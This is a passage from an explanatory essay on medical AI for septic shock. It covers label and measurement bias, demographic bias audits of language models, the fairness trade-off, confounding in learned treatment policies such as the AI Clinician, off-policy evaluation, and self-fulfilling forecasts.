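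*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the findings of racial bias come from one algorithm at one medical centre. But the manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients nationally and found the same bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new training label that combined health with cost reduced the excess to 7,758.

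Even a count of chronic conditions is a proxy for health. A condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who seldom see a doctor look healthier than they are.

### Results that exist only for patients whom doctors tested

The same difficulty arises whenever a label comes from a test, because the hospital has results only for the patients its doctors chose to test. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. For example, if the invented system's label were a second infection, the training data would contain only the infections that a doctor had looked for.

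Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found a way around this problem for heart attacks. They used records of 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital. Doctors tested for a blocked coronary artery after only 2.9 percent of the visits, using either a stress test or catheterisation, in which a cardiologist injects dye into the arteries and takes X-rays. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment with open-heart surgery or a stent, a tube that holds the artery open.

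Wasted tests were fairly easy to find because the tested patients had results. Among the 20% of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, testing cost about $1.35 million for each year of life saved. That is nine times the $150,000 limit that health economists commonly use.

Missed heart attacks were harder to find. Even in the group with the highest predicted risk, doctors had tested only 38.3 percent of patients. They might have overlooked the danger in the rest, or they might have seen something missing from the model's data, such as how ill a patient looked. The model's forecasts couldn't settle this. They implied 2,738 positive results among the untested high-risk patients, about ten times the 266 that doctors had found in the same part of the data, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered implausible. When they added ECG recordings for the patients who had them, the predicted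 risk fell for 97.5 percent of those patients, so the doctors had useful information that the model lacked.

The researchers therefore looked at what happened to the patients instead of relying on predicted test results. An untreated blockage tends to cause harm soon, so they counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of heart damage within 30 days. Under emergency doctors' existing rules, a risk above 2 percent was reason to consider a test. The rate of these events among all untested patients was 1.1 percent, which suggests doctors were right not to test most of them. But the rate was 8.26 percent in the two highest of the ten risk groups.

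The doctors might still have recognised the risk and judged these patients too frail for treatment. If so, they would at least have ordered an ECG or a troponin test, which are cheap and low-risk. The researchers therefore looked at high-risk patients who had not had one of these tests. Of those without an ECG, 4.3 percent suffered one of the harmful events, as did 6.6 percent of those without a troponin test.

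Finally, they compared patients who arrived during different shifts, because some shifts tested more patients than others and a patient's arrival time determined which staff he saw. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die in the following year than those who arrived during the shifts that tested least. Across all patients, the shift made no significant difference to the death rate.

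The effect on high-risk patients seems too large to come from testing alone. In one example from the study, the shifts with the most testing tested 19.9 percent of high-risk patients, and those with the least tested 16.8 percent. With a gap that small, most of the extra tests would have had to prevent a death. Another of the study's estimates gives a larger gap, which makes the result less extreme, but staff on the shifts that tested more may also have been more careful in other ways.

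Taken together, the evidence is still good reason to think that doctors missed some high-risk patients. The method is useful for judging a system whose reasoning can't be checked, because we don't have to assume that either the model or the doctors are right, or follow how the model combined 16,405 variables. It works best when a missed illness soon becomes obvious. A slow-growing cancer that nobody biopsied might not show up in the records for years.

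### Other ways in which bias enters

Some measurements are less accurate for some patients. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in the blood by shining light through a finger, and it tends to read too high in people with darker skin. Suppose two men both have a true oxygen saturation of 87 percent, but the device shows 88 for one and 92 for the other. The system would treat the second man as less ill. If its label for recovery also came from the oximeter, testing the system against that label would not reveal the mistake, but measuring the oxygen in a sample of arterial blood would.

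A system trained on doctors' diagnoses can repeat their mistakes. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors gave too much weight to typical symptoms of a heart attack, especially chest pain. Those doctors' diagnoses would record too few heart attacks among patients whose main symptom was nausea, so a model trained on them would underestimate the risk for such patients. If one group of patients had nausea more often, the model would miss more of that group's heart attacks.

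Other groups barely appear in the data. *12 Plagues of AI in Healthcare* (Doyen and Dadario, 2022) notes that programs for classifying skin diseases often learn from images of mostly lighter skin. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) lists the underrepresentation of ethnic minorities in transplant databases among the problems the field has to address. Overall accuracy can hide poor performance on a small group. If a group makes up 2 percent of patients, a model that is correct for 60 percent of that group and 90 percent of everyone else has an overall accuracy of 89.4 percent.

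Intensive care may have a similar problem with SOFA, a widely used score of how badly a patient's organs are failing. An academic organisation quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* says several studies found the score inaccurate for Black and White patients, in a way that would divert resources away from Black patients. This is one respondent's claim, but a hospital whose system uses SOFA should check whether it holds for its own patients.

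Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't solve these problems, as the cost algorithm showed. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) points out that someone's race is often easy to predict from their address. Researchers have also trained neural networks to recognise patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists can't do by eye. A model that can infer race doesn't necessarily use it, but a hospital can't tell whether it does by reading the list of inputs.

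### Changing only the patient's description

A language model's input also includes what doctors write about a patient's life, such as that he is homeless or has a high income. To test whether this affects the model's advice, researchers give it the same medical case several times and change only the social description.

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, using 32 different descriptions of the patient. The models recommended mental-health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as clinically indicated.

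Newer models do not necessarily do better. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases that physicians had checked. Each case was run with 32 descriptions of the patient and once with none, and GPT-5 answered the same four questions each time. Its decisions varied with the description at least as much as those of the older GPT-4o, and on several measures it seemed to be worse. OpenAI has since released newer models, and these results can't show how they behave.

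*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports on three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. Qwen recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and suggested that women needed less pain medication.

Audits for bias differ considerably in what they find. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises several that tested emergency triage. In one, swapping the patient's sex changed 9.9 to 43.8 percent of the answers, depending on which of five commercial models was used. Another used what had happened to the patients to judge whether changes in priority were harmful. It found that a psychiatric history, homelessness, age, substance use or frequent visits led to harmful changes, but that race, language and insurance did not.

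The same paper points out that researchers rarely measure how often a model's answers change when it is given the same case twice. For example, if swapping the patient's sex changes 12 percent of answers, but rerunning the identical case changes 9 percent, most of the apparent effect of sex could be random variation.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) avoids most of this variation by turning off random sampling when the models answer. It also tells the models to ignore non-clinical details such as race, housing and insurance. But each altered case includes a phrase about the patient that the baseline lacks. Some models might change their answers after any added phrase, so a baseline with an irrelevant phrase of similar length would help.

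The system isn't always wrong to give different advice to patients with the same illness or injury. A homeless man with pneumonia may need a hospital bed because he has nowhere to recover. Giving a woman less pain relief than a man with the same injury is much harder to justify.

### Checks that don't require following the reasoning

The easiest check is to ask the developers exactly what the system predicts, and over what period. The hospital can then take patients from different groups who have the same score and compare them on the outcome it cares about. Obermeyer and colleagues used this comparison to discover that groups with the same scores were not equally ill. The comparison requires some record of that outcome, and it may not reveal why the groups differ. Even if the system predicts the right outcome, its inputs can be faulty, such as oximeter readings that are too high.

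A hospital should also compare the system's errors in each group against a measurement that doesn't share the label's faults. For oxygen, that could be arterial blood, and for chronic illness, laboratory results taken from everyone in a sample. Small groups are a problem here. If the system forecasts 10 deaths among 40 patients and 13 die, the difference could easily be chance. The comparison also fails if doctors measured the outcome mainly in patients they already suspected of being ill. (Repeating it after the system is in use is part of monitoring, which a later section covers.)

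Altering one attribute of a case is quick, and engineers can do it before the system advises on any real patient. But this check would have found nothing wrong with the cost algorithm, because race wasn't among its inputs and changing a patient's race would have left every score the same. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of something as complex as ethnicity are as easy to change as a name. If engineers changed the ethnicity recorded for the man with septic shock, his address and his years without a family doctor would stay the same.

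### Why the system can't be equally fair in every sense

Suppose the hospital compares two groups of 1,000 patients each. In group A, 400 will die, and in group B, 200 will. The system flags patients with a high predicted risk of death, and the hospital wants it to treat both groups equally.

One reasonable requirement is equal error rates. Across groups, the system should flag the same share of patients who will die and wrongly flag the same share of those who will survive. Another is equal calibration, which here means that flagged patients should have the same risk of death whatever their group.

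If the system flags 75 percent of the patients who will die and 20 percent of those who will survive in both groups, its error rates are equal. In group A, where 400 of 1,000 patients die, it flags 300 of them and 120 survivors, so 71 percent of flagged patients die. In group B, where 200 of 1,000 die, it flags 150 of them and 160 survivors, so only 48 percent of flagged patients die. To reach 71 percent in group B while still flagging the same 150 patients who die, the system could wrongly flag only 60 survivors. That would lower its false-alarm rate in group B from 20 percent to 7.5 percent, so the two groups' error rates would no longer be equal.

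The conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If p is the share of a group that will die, s the share of those deaths that the system flags, and f the share of survivors it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged patients who die = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the system catches the same share of deaths in two groups and wrongly flags the same share of survivors, but one group has a higher death rate. The share of flagged patients who die must then differ between the groups, unless the system catches no deaths or never raises a false alarm. Loftus and colleagues credit Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova with proving that equal error rates and equal calibration can't both hold, except in special cases such as perfect prediction or equal risk in the two groups. Collecting more data on the smaller group may reduce the errors, but it won't remove the conflict while the system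 still makes mistakes.

The hospital therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters more for each use. For hydrocortisone, calibration seems to matter more because the specialist acts on the percentages. If a forecast of 29 percent meant 29 percent for men but 36 percent for women, she would underestimate the danger to women. For an alarm that summons a doctor to a deteriorating patient, the share of dangerous cases it misses may matter more, since patients in a group with a higher share of missed cases would get help less often when they needed it.

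## Learning from records which treatment works

Even if the developers chose a sensible label and the system predicts it equally well for every group of patients, its advice on hydrocortisone could be wrong. To advise on the drug, the system has to estimate how this man would fare with it and without it, and it can do so only from earlier patients whose doctors gave the drug or withheld it. Those doctors often made their decisions for reasons related to the patients' risk of dying.

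### Forecasts and treatment effects

A forecast gives the share of similar patients who died after receiving a drug, P(death | drug). To decide on treatment, doctors need the share who would die if all such patients were given the drug, P(death | do(drug)). The two numbers agree when doctors assign the drug at random, as in a randomised trial, but can differ widely when doctors choose who gets it.

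A medical record shows how much fluid a patient received, not how much he needed, and the difference is easy to overlook. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance*, a review of AI for managing fluids in sepsis, describes an early model that predicted intensive-care patients' fluid requirements for their second day with 77.8 percent accuracy. If doctors habitually give too much fluid, a model that predicts their behaviour perfectly will recommend too much as well.

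Confounding by indication is the distortion that arises because doctors give a treatment to patients who already differ in risk. These invented figures cover 2,000 patients, half of them severely ill:

| Patients | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 320 of 800 died (40%) | 100 of 200 died (50%) |
| Mild | 10 of 200 died (5%) | 80 of 800 died (10%) |
| All | 330 of 1,000 died (33%) | 180 of 1,000 died (18%) |

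The drug helps in both severe and mild cases, yet overall, 33 percent of patients who took it died, compared with 18 percent of those who did not take it. This is because doctors gave it mostly to severe cases, who were far more likely to die anyway. A system that has no data on severity would advise against the drug, and its forecasts would still be accurate as long as doctors kept prescribing in the same way.

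If the system can see severity, it can correct the comparison by calculating the death rate within each group and then averaging over all the patients:

P(death | do(drug)) = Σₛ P(s) × P(death | drug, s)

Here s is the severity. Half the patients are severe cases, so the death rate is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 5 = 22.5 percent with the drug and 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 30 percent without it. The drug saves 7.5 patients in every 100.

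A rough measure of severity may not be enough. Suppose a score in the record correctly classifies 80 percent of severe cases and 80 percent of mild ones. Among patients with a high score, about 38 percent die with the drug and 30 percent without it. Among those with a low score, 22.5 percent die with the drug and 12 percent without it. The drug still looks harmful in both groups because, within each group, doctors gave it more often to the patients who were actually severely ill.

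The system's warning against hydrocortisone could have arisen this way. Doctors tend to add the drug when the noradrenaline dose is climbing, and they also notice signs, such as mottled skin, that may never be recorded. But if doctors withheld steroids from patients they considered beyond help, the untreated group would include many deaths that no drug could have prevented, which would make hydrocortisone look better than it is. So the specialist can't assume that the system underestimates the drug's benefit.

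The same difficulty affects research on vasopressors, the group of drugs that includes noradrenaline. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* reviews studies of starting these drugs before patients have received all their fluids. Studies of past records contradicted one another. The reviewers attribute this to confounding by severity and to wide differences in how the studies defined starting early and completing the fluids. In two large randomised trials, starting early in all patients did not improve survival.

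### The asthma case

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues tell the story in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The most accurate model was a neural network. On one set of patients its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (The AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients, is the chance that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.)

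Another method was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that it lowered their risk of dying below that of the general population. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that lowered their risk.

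The neural network had learned from similar data, so the researchers assumed that it had also learned that asthma lowered the risk. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining it without the asthma entry, but they rejected it because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. It might have learned, for example, that pregnancy was protective, if pregnant women also received more aggressive care. They chose a logistic regression model instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but it had a single weight for asthma, which they could change.

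Caruana and colleagues later returned to the problem with a more accurate kind of readable model:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies, and g converts the probability of death to a scale on which the contributions add up. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one measurement, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. The last sum covers a few pairs of measurements, each of which can be drawn as a colored map. With 46 measurements per patient, the model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. This gain is most of the neural network's lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression on the same patients.

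The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, and anyone reading the model could see it. An expert could delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients. The researchers suspected the same cause but wanted to investigate before changing anything. In slides from 2022, Caruana points out that the original model is right for a health insurer, which only needs to know how many patients will die under usual care, but that it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

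Doctors could spot this error in the readable model because they would find it odd that asthma protects people with pneumonia. A specialist would have no such reason to doubt a curve showing that hydrocortisone did more harm at lower body temperatures. Deleting a graph may not remove the whole error. The pneumonia data also recorded wheezing, and some of asthma's false protective effect could have remained in the graph for wheezing.

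### How a system learns a treatment policy

Treating sepsis takes a series of decisions, each of which affects the patient's condition when the doctor makes the next. A rule that gives a treatment for every condition is called a policy, and reinforcement learning is a way of finding one that leads to good results over the whole series. The best-known attempt for sepsis is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors. They developed it from 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston hospital, in five steps:

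1. They cut each patient's record into four-hour blocks and used 48 variables to sort the blocks into 750 groups of similar condition, called states.
2. They divided the doses of fluid and of vasopressors into five levels each, which gave 25 possible actions in every block.
3. For each state and action, they counted how often patients went on to each of the other states, to discharge or to death. The counts gave T(s′ | s, a), the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a.
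4. They assigned a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if he had died.
5. A program then used these probabilities and rewards to calculate the value of every action in every state, and selected the action with the highest value in each state. It repeated the calculation until its choices stopped changing.

The value of an action in the last step is

Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

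where R(s′) is the reward on reaching the next state, V(s′) is the value of continuing from there under the policy, and γ, set at 0.99, counts later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. The resulting policy used less fluid than the doctors had, and more vasopressor.

Confounding can enter at the third step. If doctors raised the vasopressor dose when a patient looked grey and clammy, and none of the 48 variables captured his appearance, the patient's poor prognosis would appear in the counts as an effect of the higher dose.

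Rare actions cause a separate problem. Suppose that in one state half the patients survive whatever their doctors do, and that doctors tried ten unusual actions on five patients each. For any one action, the chance that at least four of the five patients survive is 19 percent, but the chance that this happens for at least one of the ten actions is 87 percent. The program picks the action with the highest value, so it would probably choose one whose patients had survived by luck. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) reports a criticism from 2019 that this could lead to dangerous advice for the sickest patients, because the usual treatments for them have consistently poor results while the rare ones have high but unreliable values.

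*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes learned policies that tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very severe organ failure. Nearly all such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the program estimated that doing almost nothing might be better. In another test, intubation was the only treatment available to the program, and it recommended intubation far more often than doctors did because it identified patients who needed more care but had no other treatment to select. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

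The policy can also depend on how the developers sort patients into states. Gottesman and colleagues kept the patients and the learning method the same throughout, but repeated the sorting into 100 states from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26 percent of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14 percent.

Komorowski's team guarded against rare actions by excluding any transition they had seen fewer than five times. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a later reply to critics, reports that more than 5 percent of clinicians' decisions matched the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, at most 5 percent did. Zhang and colleagues used a more cautious method, conservative Q-learning, for their steroid-dosing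 model. It lowers the estimated value of actions that are uncommon in the data, which reduces the risk of being misled by lucky results but doesn't remove confounding from common actions.

### Estimating the value of an untried policy

Before anyone treats patients according to a new policy, the developers need some idea of whether it would do better than doctors. Estimating this from patients whom doctors treated in their own way is called off-policy evaluation. The usual approach gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy:

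wₙ = Πₜ [ πₑ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ) ]

V̂ = (1/N) × Σₙ wₙRₙ

πₑ is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment patient n received in block t, and π_b is the probability that doctors would. Π means multiplying the ratios πₑ/π_b over the patient's whole stay. Rₙ is the patient's total reward, N is the number of patients, and V̂ is the estimated value of the new policy.

Suppose there is only one decision to make, the policy always withholds hydrocortisone from a certain kind of patient, and doctors withheld it from a quarter of those patients. Each untreated patient gets a weight of 1/0.25, or 4, because he represents himself and three patients who received the drug. Those three get a weight of zero.

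When treatment involves a series of decisions, few patients receive the policy's preferred action every time. In the data that Gottesman and colleagues used, the average stay lasted 13 blocks. If doctors chose the preferred action half the time, independently in each block, only one in 8,192 (2¹³) patients with a stay of that length would match throughout. Matches become rarer the more a policy departs from what doctors do, so the records provide the least evidence about a system that recommends new ways of treating patients.

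Gottesman and colleagues tested their policy on 3,855 patients and found that on average only 25 had a weight above zero. Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 blocks, so they were not typical. Even a policy of always taking the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

With so few matches, the estimates were very unreliable. The true value had to lie between −100 and +100, but the basic methods gave results that were too large by many orders of magnitude. Weighted versions, which divide by the total weight instead of the number of patients, gave more believable figures but introduced a bias. One of them ranked never giving any fluid or vasopressor as the best policy. The only patients who matched that policy were those whose doctors thought they needed neither, and most of them were not very ill. A model of the patients' progress predicted a value of about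 70, even though a value of about 50 would have meant that nobody died.

Komorowski's team used a weighted method for the AI Clinician. To avoid weights of zero, they assumed that the policy would take its recommended action 99 percent of the time and another action otherwise. Using records from 128 other hospitals, they estimated the policy's value at 84.5 and the doctors' at 56.9. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) describes a successor that also scored better than doctors by three such methods. Its developers had to limit each patient's weight to between 10⁻³⁰ and 10¹⁰, and even within those limits some patients could count far more than others.

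The AI Clinician's developers also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses had been close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues, including three of those developers, found the same pattern for their own policy, for one that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody, so the pattern is not good evidence for the AI Clinician's policy. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most of the recommended doses were small compared with the largest that doctors gave, so patients whose doses were far from the recommendation were mainly the very ill.

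### Critics and later tests of the AI Clinician

Among other criticisms of the AI Clinician, Jeter and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the method evaluates such a policy using only the healthiest patients. They added that the same bias couldn't explain the AI Clinician's score, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. This shows that it hadn't simply learned to do nothing. But if the method can score an obviously bad policy above doctors, a high score is weak evidence for any other policy.

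The reply is more convincing on other points. The critics hadn't reproduced the AI Clinician, because they had built their own model from 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. This left out patients for whom the decision was whether to start a drug. Komorowski and colleagues also showed that 22.47 percent of the simulated patients in their model died, compared with 22.5 percent of real patients. This is reassuring about the model of ordinary care, but it can't show what would happen under the new policy, because the simulated patients received the doctors' treatments.

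They agreed that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and said the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to the system's advice, notes that newer methods depend on the same kind of evaluation, so they have no reliable benchmark either.

The developers then planned tests in British hospitals. Imperial College London's March 2022 protocol, *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, covers a study called XP1. According to Veeva's trial listing, XP1 would begin as a silent trial at two NHS trusts, so that researchers could compare the system's recommendations with the doctors' decisions. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* describes the next study, in which the system would run in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. XP2 would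 show clinicians the recommendations to test whether they accepted the tool and whether it worked technically, in preparation for later trials. Neither study could therefore establish that patients live longer when doctors follow the advice.

The best evidence, the two randomised trials of early vasopressors, doesn't support the AI Clinician's general preference for more vasopressor and less fluid. The trials don't refute the AI Clinician, though, because it adjusts the dose to each patient and they applied one strategy to everybody.

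### Emulating a randomised trial

Researchers can avoid some of these errors by asking a narrower question and using target trial emulation. They write down the randomised trial they would like to run, then look in the records for patients who fit each part of it. For hydrocortisone, they might include adults whose noradrenaline dose had just passed a set level. They would compare starting the drug within six hours with not starting it, follow every patient from when the dose passed that level, and count deaths over 30 days. They would adjust for everything on record at the start that might have influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's survival.

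Fixing the start of follow-up prevents a mistake that can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die on the first day, before anyone has received the drug. On the second day, half of the remaining 900 get it. The drug has no effect, and 20 percent of each half die. Comparing everyone who ever received the drug with everyone who never did would give death rates of 20 percent and about 35 percent, because all 100 early deaths would be counted in the untreated group.

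*Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) emulated a trial comparing noradrenaline alone with adding vasopressin or adrenaline in patients who had already started noradrenaline. The findings were checked in a second American database, which helps to rule out the peculiarities of one hospital as an explanation. But if doctors everywhere add vasopressin for the same unrecorded reason, the same error will appear in both databases.

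Treating the result as the effect of the drug requires three main assumptions. The treatment in the records must be the same as the one under consideration, so a study that lumps together large and small doses of hydrocortisone is little help in judging either. Every kind of patient must have had some chance of receiving each treatment. And among patients who look alike in the records, the choice of treatment must have been unrelated to their risk, which researchers call the absence of unmeasured confounding.

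The data can reveal some failures of the second assumption, for example if every patient on a very high dose of noradrenaline received hydrocortisone. But no statistical test can confirm the third assumption, as Gottesman and colleagues stress. Without severity, the table of 2,000 patients would show only that 330 of the 1,000 treated patients and 180 of the 1,000 untreated patients died. These records would be the same whether the drug was harmful and given at random or helpful and given mainly to severely ill patients.

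After the adjustments, researchers could still compare treated and untreated patients on something hydrocortisone can't have affected, such as a blood test taken before the first dose but left out of the adjustments. A large difference would show that the groups weren't comparable. If there were no difference, the groups could still differ in some other way.

### How large the hidden error could be

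Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to overturn a result. Let a be how many times more common the factor is among treated patients than among untreated ones, and b how many times higher the risk of death is in patients who have it. The factor can inflate the ratio of the two death rates by at most

B = ab / (a + b − 1)

In the table of 2,000 patients, severe illness is four times as common among those who got the drug as among those who didn't (80 percent versus 20). Severe illness multiplies the risk of death by eight with the drug and by five without it. Using the larger figure, B is 32/11, or about 2.9. The observed ratio of death rates is 33/18, or 1.83, and dividing it by 2.9 gives 0.63. Someone who suspected a hidden factor of this strength could therefore conclude only that the drug's effect lies somewhere between cutting deaths by 37 percent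 and nearly doubling them. The true ratio, 22.5/30 or 0.75, falls in that range.

The same calculation applies to the invented system's advice. Its two forecasts, 41 and 29 percent, have a ratio of 1.41. To explain the whole gap, an unrecorded factor would have to be about 2.2 times as common among patients who received hydrocortisone and also multiply their risk of death by about 2.2, beyond everything the system already accounts for. An experienced nurse's impression that a patient is getting worse might be that strong, although the lactate and the noradrenaline dose would already reflect part of it. The specialist should therefore ask the developers for this figure, and then ask her colleagues what they base the decision to give steroids on.

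The range widens quickly for a series of decisions, the subject of *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020). If hidden factors could make each ratio in a patient's weight wrong by a factor of 1.2, the weight could be wrong by a factor of almost 11 (1.2¹³) after 13 blocks.

### Forecasts that make themselves come true

Once doctors act on a system's forecasts, the forecasts affect later records. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give an example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital decides not to offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent. A model puts the chance at 9 percent for patients who have severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. When the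 developers retrain the model on these deaths, its forecast for such patients falls to 0 percent. ECMO might meanwhile have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital would have no way to tell.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a harmful model need not become visibly less accurate. In a hypothetical example, a hospital has given radiotherapy to everyone with a certain terminal cancer and now wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with the better forecasts, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefited.

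Some invented numbers show the effect on accuracy. Suppose 100 patients have slow tumors and 100 have fast ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 of the patients with slow tumors and 40 of those with fast tumors survive for six months. Without radiotherapy, only 20 of those with fast tumors survive that long. The model has caused 20 early deaths, yet its AUC has risen from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups. A hospital that tracked only AUC would think the model had improved.

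The proof covers a simple setting, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups. The researchers also show that AUC sometimes rises when a model helps patients, so a rise or fall means little unless one knows what doctors did before. A model is well calibrated if its predicted death rates match the actual ones. The researchers show that if this is true both before and after doctors begin to use the model, it hasn't changed any outcomes and so was useless for deciding treatment. In the radiotherapy example, the forecast of 40 percent survival for fast tumors would be far too high, which would at least be a reason to investigate.

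A successful model can also look inaccurate because doctors acted on its warnings. If a program warns that a patient's blood pressure will collapse within six hours and the doctors prevent it, the warning counts as a false alarm. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the models whose warnings are followed by the most effective treatment may therefore appear the least accurate.

Some forecasts do no harm but still make it impossible to learn whether they were right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes forecasts that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. When doctors withdraw life support because of a forecast, no one can tell from the record whether the patient would have died anyway. Prince and colleagues suggest giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite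 a bleak forecast. This would help, although those patients may have been the ones who looked most likely to recover.

Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that forecast the outcome under a stated treatment, ideally learned from randomised trials. The invented system already takes this form, with one forecast with hydrocortisone and one without, but that doesn't fully protect it from error. If the hospital follows its advice for several years, hardly any patients like this man will receive the drug, and the estimate of 41 percent will be based on increasingly old cases. If the estimate was wrong to begin with, the new records won't correct it.

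### Whether more records help

The invented system learned from several million patients. Having so many reduces errors that come from chance, but does not necessarily make up for faults in the records. An action that doctors tried on five patients in one hospital may have been tried on 5,000 across a country, which is enough to distinguish benefit from luck. Rare groups, such as patients with both septic shock and liver failure, become large enough to study. More records also produce more matches for off-policy evaluation, but the number grows slowly. In the example of 13 decisions, each with an even chance of agreement, the developers would need more than 800,000 patients to find 100 whose treatment matched throughout.

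Confounding doesn't shrink this way. In the table of 2,000 patients, the drug appears to raise the death rate by 15 percentage points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 4 points either way. With two million patients and the same prescribing habits, the margin would be about a tenth of a point. The drug actually lowers the death rate by 7.5 points, so the extra patients would only make a wrong answer look more precise. A larger sample also doesn't remove errors in labels and measurements that always run in the same direction.

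Adding different kinds of records can reduce confounding that would remain with more records of the same kind. If the confounding came from something that nurses write in their notes, adding the notes would reduce it. The developers would have to check when each measurement was taken, because hydrocortisone tends to lower the noradrenaline dose a patient needs the next day, and adjusting for that later dose would hide part of hydrocortisone's benefit. Records from hospitals with different treatment customs can help in the same way as the emergency shifts that Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared, because a patient's treatment then depends mainly on where the ambulance took him. This works only if the hospitals have similar patients and the rest of their care is similar.

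### What a language model adds

A language model that has read the reports of randomised trials can use comparisons that, unlike those in hospital records, are not distorted by doctors' judgement. The reports of CORTICUS, ADRENAL and APROCCHSS give death rates for patients who were randomly assigned to receive hydrocortisone. A mixed system could use those results to correct a predictor that had learned from confounded records.

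But the reports mostly give averages for all the patients in a trial and for a few large subgroups. They don't contain the individual histories from which a system could learn that a 62-year-old man with falling lactate and rising noradrenaline should not get the drug. The model's training text also includes many studies of past records. On early vasopressors, for instance, it would include the conflicting observational studies as well as the two trials, and learning to continue text doesn't ensure that the model gives the trials more weight.

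The trials are more useful for checking the predictor, and their published averages are enough for a simple check. In ADRENAL, hydrocortisone made no clear difference to deaths, so the system's estimates of the drug's effect should average close to zero for patients who would have qualified for that trial. An average harm of 12 points would be strong evidence of confounding. A result near zero would be encouraging, but the system could still have mixed up the patients the drug helps with those it harms.

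## Who should prevail when the system and the specialist disagree

Suppose the system's estimates for hydrocortisone match the trials, and a further trial shows that it chooses treatment better than specialists do. The system will still be wrong about some patients, and the specialist will be right about some of those. The hospital can carry out the system's recommendation against her judgement (a system override) or let her set it aside (a specialist veto). It has to choose in advance, because a patient in septic shock can't wait while doctors decide whose judgement to follow.

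### What a veto gains and costs

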